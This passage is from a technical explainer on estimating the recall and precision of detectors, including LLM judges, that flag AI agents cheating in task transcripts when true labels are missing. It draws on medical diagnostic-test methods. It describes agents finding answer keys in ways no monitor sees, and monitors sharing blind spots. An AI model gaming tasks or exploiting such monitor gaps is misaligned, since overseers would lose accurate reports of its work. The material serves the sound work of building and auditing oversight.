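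A heart study that Alonzo uses as an example shows how large the correction can be. Doctors gave 487 patients with chest pain a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test of the heart under exertion. Only 78 then had angiography to determine whether they had coronary artery disease. They made up 63% of the patients who tested positive and 7% of those who tested negative. Among these 78, the test's recall was 74.1%, and the correction lowered it to 24.0%.

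The lower figure is also doubtful. Of the 28 patients who had angiography after a negative test, 15 had the disease. The correction applies that rate to all 407 patients who tested negative, which gives about 218 with the disease. But doctors may well have chosen those 28 for angiography because something else about them was worrying. Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that avoids assuming the 28 are representative by trying every possible number of ill patients among those not checked. With these data, recall could be anywhere between 10% and 83%.

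Evaluators can get better estimates if they know why people checked some units and not others. They can record the reasons, such as an agent's score or another detector's verdict, and apply the correction separately within each group. They can also weight each checked unit by the inverse of its chance of being checked, so that an event found in a one-in-ten sample counts as ten. Alonzo also covers "doubly robust" estimators, which combine a model of who gets checked with a model of who has the disease. These give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct, but they cannot correct for a reason that nobody recorded.

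### Re-checking only the disagreements

If A and B agree on 9,663 transcripts and disagree on 337, one option is to accept the agreements and have people adjudicate the rest. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. They used it widely in the 1990s, when tests that copy and detect a microbe's DNA appeared to find infections missed by the established method of growing the microbe in a culture.

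In the worked example, the evaluator assumes that the 50 transcripts both detectors flagged are all events, although 2 are false alarms. Adjudication finds 32 more events among the transcripts that only A flagged and 12 among those that only B flagged, for a total of 94. A's recall therefore appears to be 82 out of 94, or 87%. This estimate is too high mainly because the evaluator assumes that the transcripts neither detector flagged are clean, when 8 of them are events.

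In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (2001) called the method biased and unscientific. Using a typical published example, he argued that it can overestimate both sensitivity and specificity by clinically important amounts. He also objected in principle to letting the new test help decide who counts as infected. Nobody re-examines an infected person whom both tests missed, so the miss never counts against the new test.

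Green, Black and Johnson partly defended discrepant analysis. They studied a common version in which researchers re-test only the specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on the old one. For chlamydia tests, they found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than when the labels came from culture alone. But the bias in sensitivity depended critically on the specificity of culture. The same pattern appears in the worked example, where A is the new test and B is the old one.

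| How the evaluator labels the transcripts | A's apparent recall | A's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80% | 98.0% |
| Uses B's verdicts as labels | 31% | 97.7% |
| Checks every disagreement | 87% | 98.0% |
| Checks only transcripts that A alone flagged | 43% | 98.0% |

A's apparent recall is 43% because nobody re-checks the transcripts that only B flagged, so B's 97 false alarms among them count as events that A missed. If B never raised a false alarm, A's apparent recall under the same procedure would be 87%. A one-point change in B's specificity therefore moves A's apparent recall by 44 points. The defence is much weaker for rare events, because even a very specific old detector can raise more false alarms than there are events.

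Other assessments mostly agreed on the direction of the bias. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that discrepant analysis usually makes a test look better than it is. McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, reviewed several modelling studies in which the bias favoured the new test under most conditions, though its size ranged from small to large across models.

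In its 2007 guidance, the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, rejected the practice of resolving only the cases where two tests disagree. It said it knew of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by doing this, even with a perfect adjudicator. Resolving the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. Rerunning either test does not help, and neither does using an unreliable adjudicator. Running an LLM judge a second time on disputed transcripts would therefore be a poor way to settle them.

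The FDA also objected to scoring a test against a combination of methods that includes the test itself. Evaluators do this whenever they score detectors against the detectors' own majority vote. The two-of-three rule from the previous section accepts 75 transcripts, and A flagged 68 of them. Against that list, A's recall is 91%, B's is 76% and C's is 65%, each at least 11 points too high.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003), an earlier draft, proposed a correction in which the evaluator adjudicates all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusts the estimates for the sampling. The draft cautioned that the sample may have to be so large that checking everything would be simpler. When events are rare, most of the agreements are units that neither detector flagged, and nearly all of those units contain no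 event.

### A list of known events and nothing else

With positive-unlabelled data, the evaluator has no confirmed negatives. Suppose the list of known events contains 25 of the 100 cheating transcripts, and A flags 20 of those 25. If the evaluator treats every other transcript as clean, A's precision appears to be 20 out of 278, or 7%, when it is really 29%.

An incomplete list distorts recall much less. If the 25 known events are a random sample of all events, the share that A flags is an unbiased estimate of its recall, and here it gives the correct 80%. With only 25 events, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%.

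The bigger concern is that the sample may not be random. In a random sample, every event would have had the same chance of being listed, but people tend to find the obvious events first. If a keyword search produced the list and A relies on similar keywords, A might flag 24 of the 25 and appear to have 96% recall. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that staff had identified by hand. If the monitor and the staff both found blatant cheating easiest to spot, the result could have been too favourable for the same reason.

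To estimate precision without confirmed negatives, the evaluator also needs the prevalence. The share of all units that are both flagged and true events equals prevalence times recall, so:

precision = prevalence × recall / flag rate

Detector A flags 2.78% of the transcripts. With a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 80%, its precision is 0.01 × 0.80 / 0.0278, or 29%. Any error in the prevalence changes the precision estimate by the same factor. The estimate would be 58% if the evaluator assumed a prevalence of 2%, and 14% if they assumed 0.5%.

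Precision cannot exceed 100%, so the formula limits prevalence to at most the flag rate divided by recall. That limit is 3.5% using A's figures and 2.7% using B's, so prevalence is at most 2.7%.

Under stronger assumptions, the evaluator can narrow this down by training a classifier to predict which transcripts are on the list. If the list is a random sample of the events, the classifier's ideal prediction for any transcript is the probability that it contains cheating multiplied by the share of cheating transcripts that are listed. For a transcript that unmistakably contains cheating, the prediction is therefore the listed share. If the average prediction for listed events kept out of training is 0.25, a list of 25 events gives an estimated total of 100.

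The calculation fails when events are hard to recognise. Suppose the model could assign listed transcripts an average probability of cheating of only 50%. The average prediction would fall to 0.125, and the evaluator would infer 200 events instead of 100. A's estimated precision would double to 58%, even though its flags had not changed.

### When the ranking survives

Some comparisons remain valid even when the scores are wrong. Detector A caught 80 known events and detector B caught 60. Since neither caught any hidden events, A's recall is a third higher than B's however many events are hidden. The gap in percentage points shrinks as the number of hidden events grows, from 20 points with 8 hidden events to 14 with 50.

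The recall ranking is certain only for detectors that contributed to the pool. Suppose a detector that didn't contribute finds 62 events, including all 8 that A and B missed. It has found more cheating than B, but only 54 of its events are among the 92 known ones, so its measured recall is 59%, below B's 65%.

Precision rankings can also remain correct. Adjudicating the pool gives the exact precision of A and B. With positive-unlabelled data, a detector's precision is its ratio of recall to flag rate, multiplied by the prevalence, which is the same for every detector. The ratio is 29 for A, 38 for B and 34 for C, so B has the highest precision at any prevalence consistent with the data. This ranking is reliable only if the known events give fair estimates of recall.

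A measure that combines precision and recall, such as F1, can rank detectors differently depending on how many events are hidden. B has the higher F1 when the total is 100 events. If the same flags contained the same 92 events but the total were above 198, A would have the higher F1. The evaluator cannot tell which ranking is right without some idea of how many events lie outside the pool.

An imperfect reference can also rank two detectors correctly. *Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth* uses a generalised form of McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers only on the units where they disagree, and assumes that a better-than-random reference classifier exists. In the worked example, A is right about 129 of the 337 disputed transcripts and B about 208. If a reference is correct on 80% of them, and its errors are independent of which detector is right, it will agree with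 A about 145 times and with B about 192 times, so B still leads, but by less. This method ranks the detectors by accuracy, which favours B here even though A finds more of the cheating. The method also fails if the reference repeats A's mistakes. A reference that agreed with A on 70% of the disputed transcripts would put A ahead.

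## Can agreement and disagreement alone reveal which detector is better?

If nobody has checked any transcripts, the evaluator has only the detectors' verdicts. Some conclusions follow from those verdicts by logic alone, but finding out which detector is better also requires an assumption about how detectors make mistakes.

### What follows without assumptions

A and B disagree about 337 transcripts. Each of these either contains cheating or doesn't, so exactly one detector is wrong about it. Together they have therefore made at least 337 errors, and one of them has made at least 169, so its accuracy is at most 98.3%. They are also both wrong about 10 transcripts on which they agree, which adds 20 errors and brings the true total to 357.

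The counts don't show which detector made more errors. A could be perfect, in which case there are 278 events and B caught 50 of them. Or B could be perfect, in which case there are 159 events and A caught 50.

The detector that agrees most with the others is not necessarily the best. A disagrees with B on 337 transcripts and with C on 343, while B and C disagree on only 246. A therefore agrees least with the others, but it has the highest recall and the highest J (recall plus specificity minus one). It disagrees more mostly because it flags more transcripts.

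*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general method. An evaluation here states how many items truly have each label and how many of those a detector labelled correctly. The method lists every evaluation that is arithmetically consistent with the verdicts. A detector that sorts 10 items into two classes has 286 conceivable evaluations. If it called four items positive and six negative, anywhere from 0 to 4 of its positives and 0 to 6 of its negatives can be right, which leaves 5 × 7 = 35 evaluations. For detector A, the same step reduces about 167 billion evaluations to 2.7 million.

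The remaining evaluations still range from perfect to entirely wrong. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) explains that this is because, for any assumed number of events, a detector's verdicts determine the difference between its correct flags and its correct non-flags, but not their sum. With 100 events, A's correct non-flags outnumber its correct flags by 9,622 whether it caught all 100 or none.

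The method can still serve as an alarm. The user sets a minimum standard, for example that every judge must be right more than half the time on every label. A program then checks, for each possible mix of true labels, whether all the judges could meet the standard. If no mix allows it, at least one judge falls short.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) tries this on 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders say which of two chatbot answers is better or call a tie. The graders were GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors. One grader preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other's totals were 4, 18 and 3. (Corrada-Emmanuel's two 2025 papers assign these totals to opposite graders, but the calculation is the same either way.) None of the 351 possible mixes of true labels lets both graders exceed 50% on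 all three labels, and any standard above 46% sets off the alarm. Measured against the votes of human experts, the worst result was 14%, on ties. The alarm therefore gives an upper limit, and real performance can be far below it.

The alarm in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) never goes off falsely if a correct answer key exists. But it can't identify which classifier falls short, and it doesn't go off when all the classifiers fail in the same way. The paper therefore recommends using enough classifiers that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once.

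The alarm is much weaker when events are rare. Suppose the evaluator requires A and B each to have recall and specificity above 95%, but their true recalls are 80% and 60%. The alarm still doesn't go off, because the 50 transcripts that both flagged could be the only events. In that case, both detectors would have perfect recall, and their specificities would be 97.7% and 98.9%.

If the evaluator is also sure that there are at least 100 events, A and B cannot both have caught nearly all of them, because they share only 50 flags. Their recalls add up to at most 150%, so at least one detector has a recall of 75% or lower, but the evaluator still can't tell which one.

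### Why two detectors are not enough

Conditional independence reduces the unknowns to two per detector, its recall and its false-positive rate, plus the prevalence. With *k* detectors, there are 2*k* + 1 unknowns. The data are the shares of cases that show each of the 2^*k* possible patterns of verdicts. Because these shares add up to one, 2^*k* − 1 of them are free to vary.

| Detectors | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
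|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With two detectors, very different situations produce the same data. All three rows below satisfy conditional independence and, apart from rounding, give the counts the evaluator sees for A and B.

| Situation | Events | Recall of A | Recall of B | False alarms of A | False alarms of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 80% | 60% | 198 | 99 |
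| Nobody raises a false alarm | 884 | 31% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody misses an event | 47 | 100% | 100% | 231 | 112 |

A is the better detector in the second row, but B is better in the third, since it catches everything A does with half the false alarms. Conditional independence alone therefore can't rank two detectors.

Having as many frequencies as unknowns also doesn't guarantee an answer. If C flagged transcripts at random, adding it would reveal nothing about A and B.

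The assumption is easy to misapply because errors can be unrelated among the events and unrelated among the event-free units, as it requires, yet still be related overall. A is wrong on 2.18% of transcripts and B on 1.39%. Multiplying those rates predicts that both are wrong on 3 transcripts, but the true number is 10, because both detectors make errors far more often on events than on other transcripts. Corrada-Emmanuel finds this mistake of multiplying overall error rates in an earlier method that estimated accuracy from agreement rates.

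### Two detectors and two groups

Two detectors can be enough if the evaluator runs them on two groups with different prevalence. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that the second group adds three free frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence, which brings the totals to six free frequencies and six unknowns. According to *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), the method assumes that the tests are conditionally independent and that each has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group.

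Suppose the evaluator has a second batch of transcripts in which 5% contain cheating instead of 1%. A's flag rate rises from 2.78% to 5.90%, and B's rises from 1.59% to 3.95%. As in the earlier comparison of two AI models, each increase is J times the change in prevalence, so the increases of 3.12 and 2.36 percentage points are in the ratio 0.78 to 0.59. The evaluator can therefore rank the detectors by J without knowing either prevalence. They need to assume conditional independence only if they want the actual recalls and specificities.

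Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. It estimated a prevalence of 2.7% among 555 people from a school district and 71.7% among 1,322 people from a sanatorium. It also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. For comparison, earlier researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis and found that the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

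The levels match well, but the order is reversed. The gaps are smaller than the standard errors, so we can't tell from either set of figures which test misses fewer cases. Both assumptions are also questionable in this example. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests here were skin tests. People with tuberculosis in a sanatorium may also be sicker than those in a school district, which would make their cases easier to detect.

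An evaluator of AI agents could use transcripts from two models as the two groups. The weak point would again be the assumption that each detector's error rates are the same in both groups, because a model that cheats more often may also cheat more openly.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With three detectors, one group is just enough. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed the algorithm usually used to find the answer. They designed it to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records without knowing the patient's true response. It alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the error rates, and is the best-known way to fit a *latent class model*, which treats the true label as unobserved and infers it from the pattern of verdicts.

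1. Make a first guess at every unit's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each detector's recall and false-positive rate.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each unit contains the event, given its pattern of verdicts.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities as fractional labels, and stop when the estimates settle.

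The majority vote labels 75 transcripts as cheating. Measured against those labels, A, B and C have the inflated recalls found earlier (91%, 76% and 65%) and false-positive rates of 2.1%, 1.0% and 1.0%.

Step 3 then applies these rates to each pattern, such as the transcripts that A and B flagged but C did not. If 75 transcripts contain cheating, the expected number of them with this pattern is 75 × 0.91 × 0.76 × 0.35, or about 17.9. Among the 9,925 transcripts without cheating, the expected number is 9,925 × 0.021 × 0.010 × 0.99, or about 2.1. The probability that a transcript with this pattern contains cheating is therefore 17.9 out of 20.0, or 89%.

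| Flagged by | Transcripts | Majority vote | Probability after one round | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 24 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| A and B | 26 | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| A and C | 18 | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| B and C | 7 | 100% | 77% | 86% |
| Only A | 210 | 0% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| Only B | 102 | 0% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Only C | 100 | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| None | 9,513 | 0% | 0.006% | 0.04% |

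Adding up these probabilities gives about 77 events. Repeating step 2 lowers the three recall estimates to 88%, 71% and 59%. The method, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", gives 81 and 84 events in the next two rounds and eventually settles at 100 events and the correct error rates.

Each round of the algorithm improves the fit, but Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, point out that it often stops at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The result can depend on the first guess, and a majority vote can be a poor starting point.

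A second solution fits equally well, because the model has two classes but nothing in it identifies which one is cheating. If the names are swapped, 99% of transcripts contain the "event", A has a recall of 2% and a specificity of 20%, and every pattern occurs exactly as often as before. Statisticians call this *label switching*. Hui and Walter's method has the same ambiguity, which they remove by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

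Another option is to build that expectation into the model as a prior, a starting belief that is then updated with the data. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the manual for the statistical software Stan, suggests priors that favour raters who are right more often than not. For two categories, its suggested prior on recall averages 83% and counts for about as much as six observed events. The prior matters little with 100 events, but with 10 it could noticeably raise a poor detector's estimated recall.

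### Ranking detectors by their covariances

A direct calculation is also possible for three detectors, and it shows where the information comes from. It uses the *covariance* of two detectors, which is the share of units that both flag minus the share they would both flag if their verdicts were unrelated.

Write *p* for prevalence, *f* for a false-positive rate and J for recall minus *f*, which is the same J as before. A's flag rate is *f*(A) + *p*J(A), and B's is *f*(B) + *p*J(B). Under conditional independence, the share of units that both flag is:

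*p* × recall(A) × recall(B) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(A) × *f*(B)

Replace each recall by *f* + J, and this becomes:

*f*(A)*f*(B) + *p*[*f*(A)J(B) + *f*(B)J(A) + J(A)J(B)]

The product of the two flag rates is the same except that its last term is *p*²J(A)J(B) instead of *p*J(A)J(B). Subtracting it leaves:

cov(A, B) = *p*(1 − *p*) × J(A) × J(B)

All the false-positive terms cancel. The worked example is easiest to do in transcript counts. Dividing the last column by 10,000 gives the covariances.

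| Pair | Both flag | Expected if unrelated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50.0 | 4.4 | 45.6 |
| A and C | 42.0 | 4.1 | 37.8 |
| B and C | 31.0 | 2.4 | 28.6 |

We can compare A with B by how strongly each is associated with C. The excess is 37.8 for A and 28.6 for B. Because C and the prevalence are common to both, the ratio of these excesses, 1.32, equals J(A)/J(B). Comparing B with C by their association with A gives excesses of 45.6 and 37.8, so J(B)/J(C) is 1.2. Together, the two ratios give J(A) : J(B) : J(C) = 0.78 : 0.59 : 0.49, which are the true values up to a common factor.

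So under conditional independence the verdicts do show which detector is better, if better means a higher J. A comes first, whereas accuracy and F1 would put B ahead of it. To calculate those other measures, the evaluator also needs the prevalence, which depends on how often all three detectors agree. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, work out the solution. Let V be the three-way covariance (the average product of the three verdicts, each measured from its own mean) divided by the square root of the product of the three pairwise covariances. Then:

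*p* = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − 1/(4 + V²))

Here V is 9.85, so *p* is either 1% or 99%, which are again the two mirror-image solutions. If *p* is 1%, J(A) is 0.78, and A's recall, which equals its flag rate plus (1 − *p*) × J(A), is 80%.

Parisi and colleagues extended the comparison to any number of detectors. They put the covariances of all pairs into a table with one row and one column per detector. Each entry off the diagonal is the product of two numbers, one for each detector in the pair. The diagonal holds each detector's own variance, which doesn't fit this pattern, so they replace it with an estimate of the value that would. The table's leading eigenvector then has one entry per detector, proportional to that detector's J. Sorting the entries ranks the detectors, provided that most are better than chance, which settles the eigenvector's sign. For A, B and C, the entries are 0.71, 0.54 and 0.45,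 in the same ratio as before.

They also used the entries as voting weights. On simulated and real data, the weighted vote was typically more accurate than most of the individual classifiers, and it gave the Dawid–Skene algorithm a better starting point than a majority vote did. With only A, B and C, the weighted vote gives the same result as a majority vote, because B and C together still outweigh A.

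### What rarity costs

The ratios above are exact because the counts in the example equal their expected values. Real counts vary, and with rare events the counts that matter are small. B and C both flag only about 31 of the 10,000 transcripts, and a count of that size typically varies by five or six either way.

The ranking depends on even fewer transcripts. The 24 that all three detectors flag count equally for A and B, so when the evaluator compares A and B by their overlap with C, the difference comes from the 18 that only A and C flagged and the 7 that only B and C flagged. In repeated samples of 10,000 transcripts, A would rank below B about 3% of the time, and C would rank above B about one time in eight. At a prevalence of 0.1%, B and C would share about 4 flags, one of them by coincidence, and the ranking of A and B would be little better than chance.

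Parisi and colleagues tested a much easier case, a simulation with 100 classifiers, 600 items and two equally common classes. The covariances between classifiers are proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prevalence, so they are about 25 times as large at a prevalence of 50% as at 1%.

Estimates of recall and the number of events are less stable than the ranking. Suppose all three detectors flagged 20 transcripts together instead of 24, while the totals for each detector and each pair stayed the same. The ratios of J would not change, but the estimated number of events would rise from 100 to about 148, and A's estimated recall would fall from 80% to 66%.

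### Is the hidden class the event?

A latent class model finds two groups of units that would explain why the detectors' verdicts are correlated, but it doesn't use a definition of cheating to find them. If all three scanners react to transcripts in which an agent searches the web, the hidden class might be "searched the web". The model's estimates would then measure how well each scanner detects searching, but they would be labeled as estimates of how well it detects cheating.

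Pepe and Janes take up this objection, which they credit to earlier work. The model estimates how accurately a test predicts a disease that nobody has defined, so in their view the accuracy is not well defined either. They add that with three tests, one cannot tell from the data whether conditional independence holds. The model has seven unknowns and only seven frequencies to fit, so it can fit them perfectly even when the assumption is false, although an impossible estimate, such as a recall above 100%, would be a warning.

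Data from three hearing tests given to 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known illustrate the danger. The model was fitted without the true status, which was then used to check the results.

| | Recall, model | Recall, true | Specificity, model | Specificity, true | J, model | J, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Test 2 | 76% | 62% | 87% | 64% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
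| Test 3 | 90% | 75% | 69% | 46% | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The model makes three poor tests look good and estimates the prevalence at 54% when it was 42%. It correctly ranks test 3 as the worst by J, but puts test 1 clearly ahead of test 2 when there is no such lead. Pepe and Janes attribute the errors to tests that tend to be wrong about the same people (see the next section). Their working paper strongly cautions against using the method with only three tests and doubts that adding more would fix the problem. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder, asking researchers to justify their assumptions with a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

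One reply is that the usual alternative, treating one imperfect method as error-free, is worse because it biases the estimates for all the others. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy without full verification* (Collins and Huynh, 2014) gives this reason for modelling the reference test's errors. The problem is common in medicine, where Walter and Irwig's review of methods for estimating error rates notes that about a third of articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard. A latent class model would have to be badly wrong to do worse than scoring A against B's verdicts, which put A's recall at 31%. But this reply shows only that an imperfect reference is also dangerous, not that the model's hidden class is the right one.

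Other researchers state the link as an assumption. *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis*, on an infection with parasitic worms, explicitly assumes that the two classes are people with and without the disease. How believable this is depends on the tests. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* combined a DNA test, an examination of the cervix and a search for parasite eggs in urine. The urine test mainly detects eggs leaving the body, not genital disease. The study included it because the same infection causes both, but for the same reason the hidden class could be infection in general rather than genital disease.

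The most convincing reply is to check the model against some confirmed cases, as Hui and Walter did with the culture-proven patients. In the hearing data, 207 people tested positive on all three tests. The model gave each of them a 99% chance of being impaired, but only 63% were. Examining 20 of them would have found about 13 with a hearing impairment, not the 20 the model predicted.

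## What if the detectors share the same blind spots?

The latent class model gave misleading results because the hearing tests tended to be wrong about the same people. Statisticians call this *conditional dependence*, the opposite of the conditional independence that the model assumes.

### Why detectors err together

Some shared blind spots come from how the detectors are built. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives the example of medical tests that measure the same biomarker. Language models used as detectors learn from overlapping text. Evaluators also often give several models the same prompt, so one badly worded rule can mislead them all.

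Shared blind spots can also come from the transcripts. If an agent finds the answer key in a step that the log doesn't record, no scanner can detect it. Some cheating is also harder to recognise, and that alone makes detectors' misses dependent, even if the detectors have nothing in common. Suppose half the events are subtle, and two detectors each catch 90% of obvious events and 30% of subtle ones, with independent misses within each group. Each has a recall of 60%, so assuming independence overall predicts that both miss 16% of events. Both in fact miss 25%, because most of their misses are subtle events.

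### Shared misses and shared false alarms

When detectors tend to miss the same true events, an evaluator can undercount the misses. Suppose that 20 of the 100 cheating transcripts show no trace of the cheating, so the detectors flag them only as often as they flag clean transcripts. The detectors do better on the other 80, so their overall recalls are still 80%, 60% and 50%. All three detectors now miss 19 events together, instead of the 4 that independence predicts. An evaluator who fits the independence-based model from the previous section would estimate that there are only 80 events and think A catches nearly all of them.

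When the detectors' errors on event-free units are dependent, shared false alarms look like real events. Suppose instead that all three detectors wrongly flag the same 50 clean transcripts, perhaps because the agent opened a file called "solutions" that the task allowed it to read. The detectors still raise 198, 99 and 99 false alarms, including these 50. The model now classifies many of the 50 as cheating because all three detectors flagged them.

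| | Truth | Estimate with 20 invisible events | Estimate with 50 shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 80 | 128 |
| Recall of A | 80% | 99.5% | 93% |
| Recall of B | 60% | 75% | 82% |
| Recall of C | 50% | 62% | 76% |
| Precision of A | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Precision of B | 38% | 38% | 67% |

Both kinds of dependence inflate estimated recall, but they bias the estimated number of events in opposite directions. An evaluator with both problems could therefore get the number of events about right and every recall estimate wrong. With either kind of dependence, the model fits the counts perfectly.

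Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, builds on a 1988 result by Uebersax to explain why such estimates are usually too favourable. Suppose the verdicts depend only on which of the model's two hidden classes a case belongs to, and true events fall in both classes. A detector's true recall is then a weighted average of its apparent recall and its apparent false-positive rate. With 20 invisible events, A's true recall is 0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 2%, or 80%. This average can't exceed the apparent recall as long as the detector flags the class the model treats as events more often than the other class. The same argument applies to specificity.

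Spencer uses a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau to illustrate the problem. They asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three ways about bad grades, and university records showed who had received a D or an F.

| Question | Missed, model | Missed, records | False positives, model | False positives, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
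| What was your worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

Graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade presumably did so however the question was worded, so the model counted them as people with good grades. Its figures imply that 45% of the graduates had received a D or F, whereas the records imply about 60%. The false-positive rates from the two sources are close, so nearly all the error came from bad grades that every wording missed.

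In both versions of the worked example, A has the highest J and C the lowest, because the dependence affects all three detectors. Dependence between only two of them can change the ranking. Suppose B and C use the same prompt and share 11 false alarms instead of 1. Their excess of joint flags rises from 28.6 to 38.6, above the 37.8 for A and C. No detector's recall or specificity has changed, but the covariance method now ranks B above A because it treats all agreement, including shared mistakes, as evidence of accuracy.

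### Why a good fit cannot settle the matter

An obvious response is to allow correlated errors in the model and see whether it fits better. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a gene variant, recommends this check when there are more than three tests. It found no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its data, and argues that independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption.

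Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong form of dependence between the tests' errors can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right, because two models can fit almost equally well and still give different accuracy estimates.

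Erosheva and Joutard name two common ways to model the dependence. A *Gaussian random effects* model gives each unit a difficulty drawn from a bell curve, which raises or lowers every detector's chance of flagging it. A *finite mixture* model sorts units into a few types, such as obvious and subtle. Both models can reproduce the same pattern of flags but imply different numbers of events among the units that few detectors flagged. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for schistosomiasis, reports that telling the two models apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests. Albert and Dodd's analyses included X-ray readings by five dentists looking for early tooth decay. R Documentation's *dentistry* lists these readings as counts of the 32 possible patterns of verdicts.

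No number of detectors can reveal how many events they all miss. The counts in the original worked example fit 100 events and independent detectors perfectly. They fit 125 events just as well if the extra 25 look clean to every detector, in which case A's recall is 64% instead of 80%. They also fit 80 events if 20 of the original 100 are harmless transcripts that look like cheating. A's recall is then still 80%, but its precision falls from 29% to 23%. Each pattern of verdicts has the same frequency in all three cases, so running the same detectors on more transcripts can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires outside information about the true labels.

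### The effective number of votes

One way to describe shared errors is to ask how many independent detectors would be as informative as the ones you have. Score a detector 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose that each of *k* detectors has an error score with variance σ² and that every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, so:

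variance of the average = [*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] / *k*² = σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*

The average of *n* independent detectors would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

If the correlation ρ between detectors is 0, every vote counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the detectors together are worth one vote. Between these values, they are worth at most 1/ρ votes, no matter how many detectors you add with the same correlation.

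*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine LLM judges from seven model families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each pair was the most common answer among 100 people. The judges had error rates of about 28% to 35%, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The effective number of votes was therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

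All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, so they shared the same wrong answer on about 29 of the 51 items. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

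Using models from different companies helped little, because errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, which left 1.94 effective votes.

Part of this correlation could come from the reference labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and if the most common human answer is doubtful, nine sensible judges may all be marked wrong on the same item. But the result was similar on a different task with fixed answers, where the panel had 1.99 effective votes. On the 179 original items with at least 80% human agreement, the panel had 2.67.

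Li, Yu and Li found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) that adding judges hardly helps. They ran 32 models on 1,000 items from each of three datasets that Kohli had also used. The same formula gave 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than the 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 that Kohli had found with nine judges. The two panels contained different models, so the drop doesn't mean that the extra judges did harm. Another panel of 32 gave 1.68 effective votes when judging whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic.

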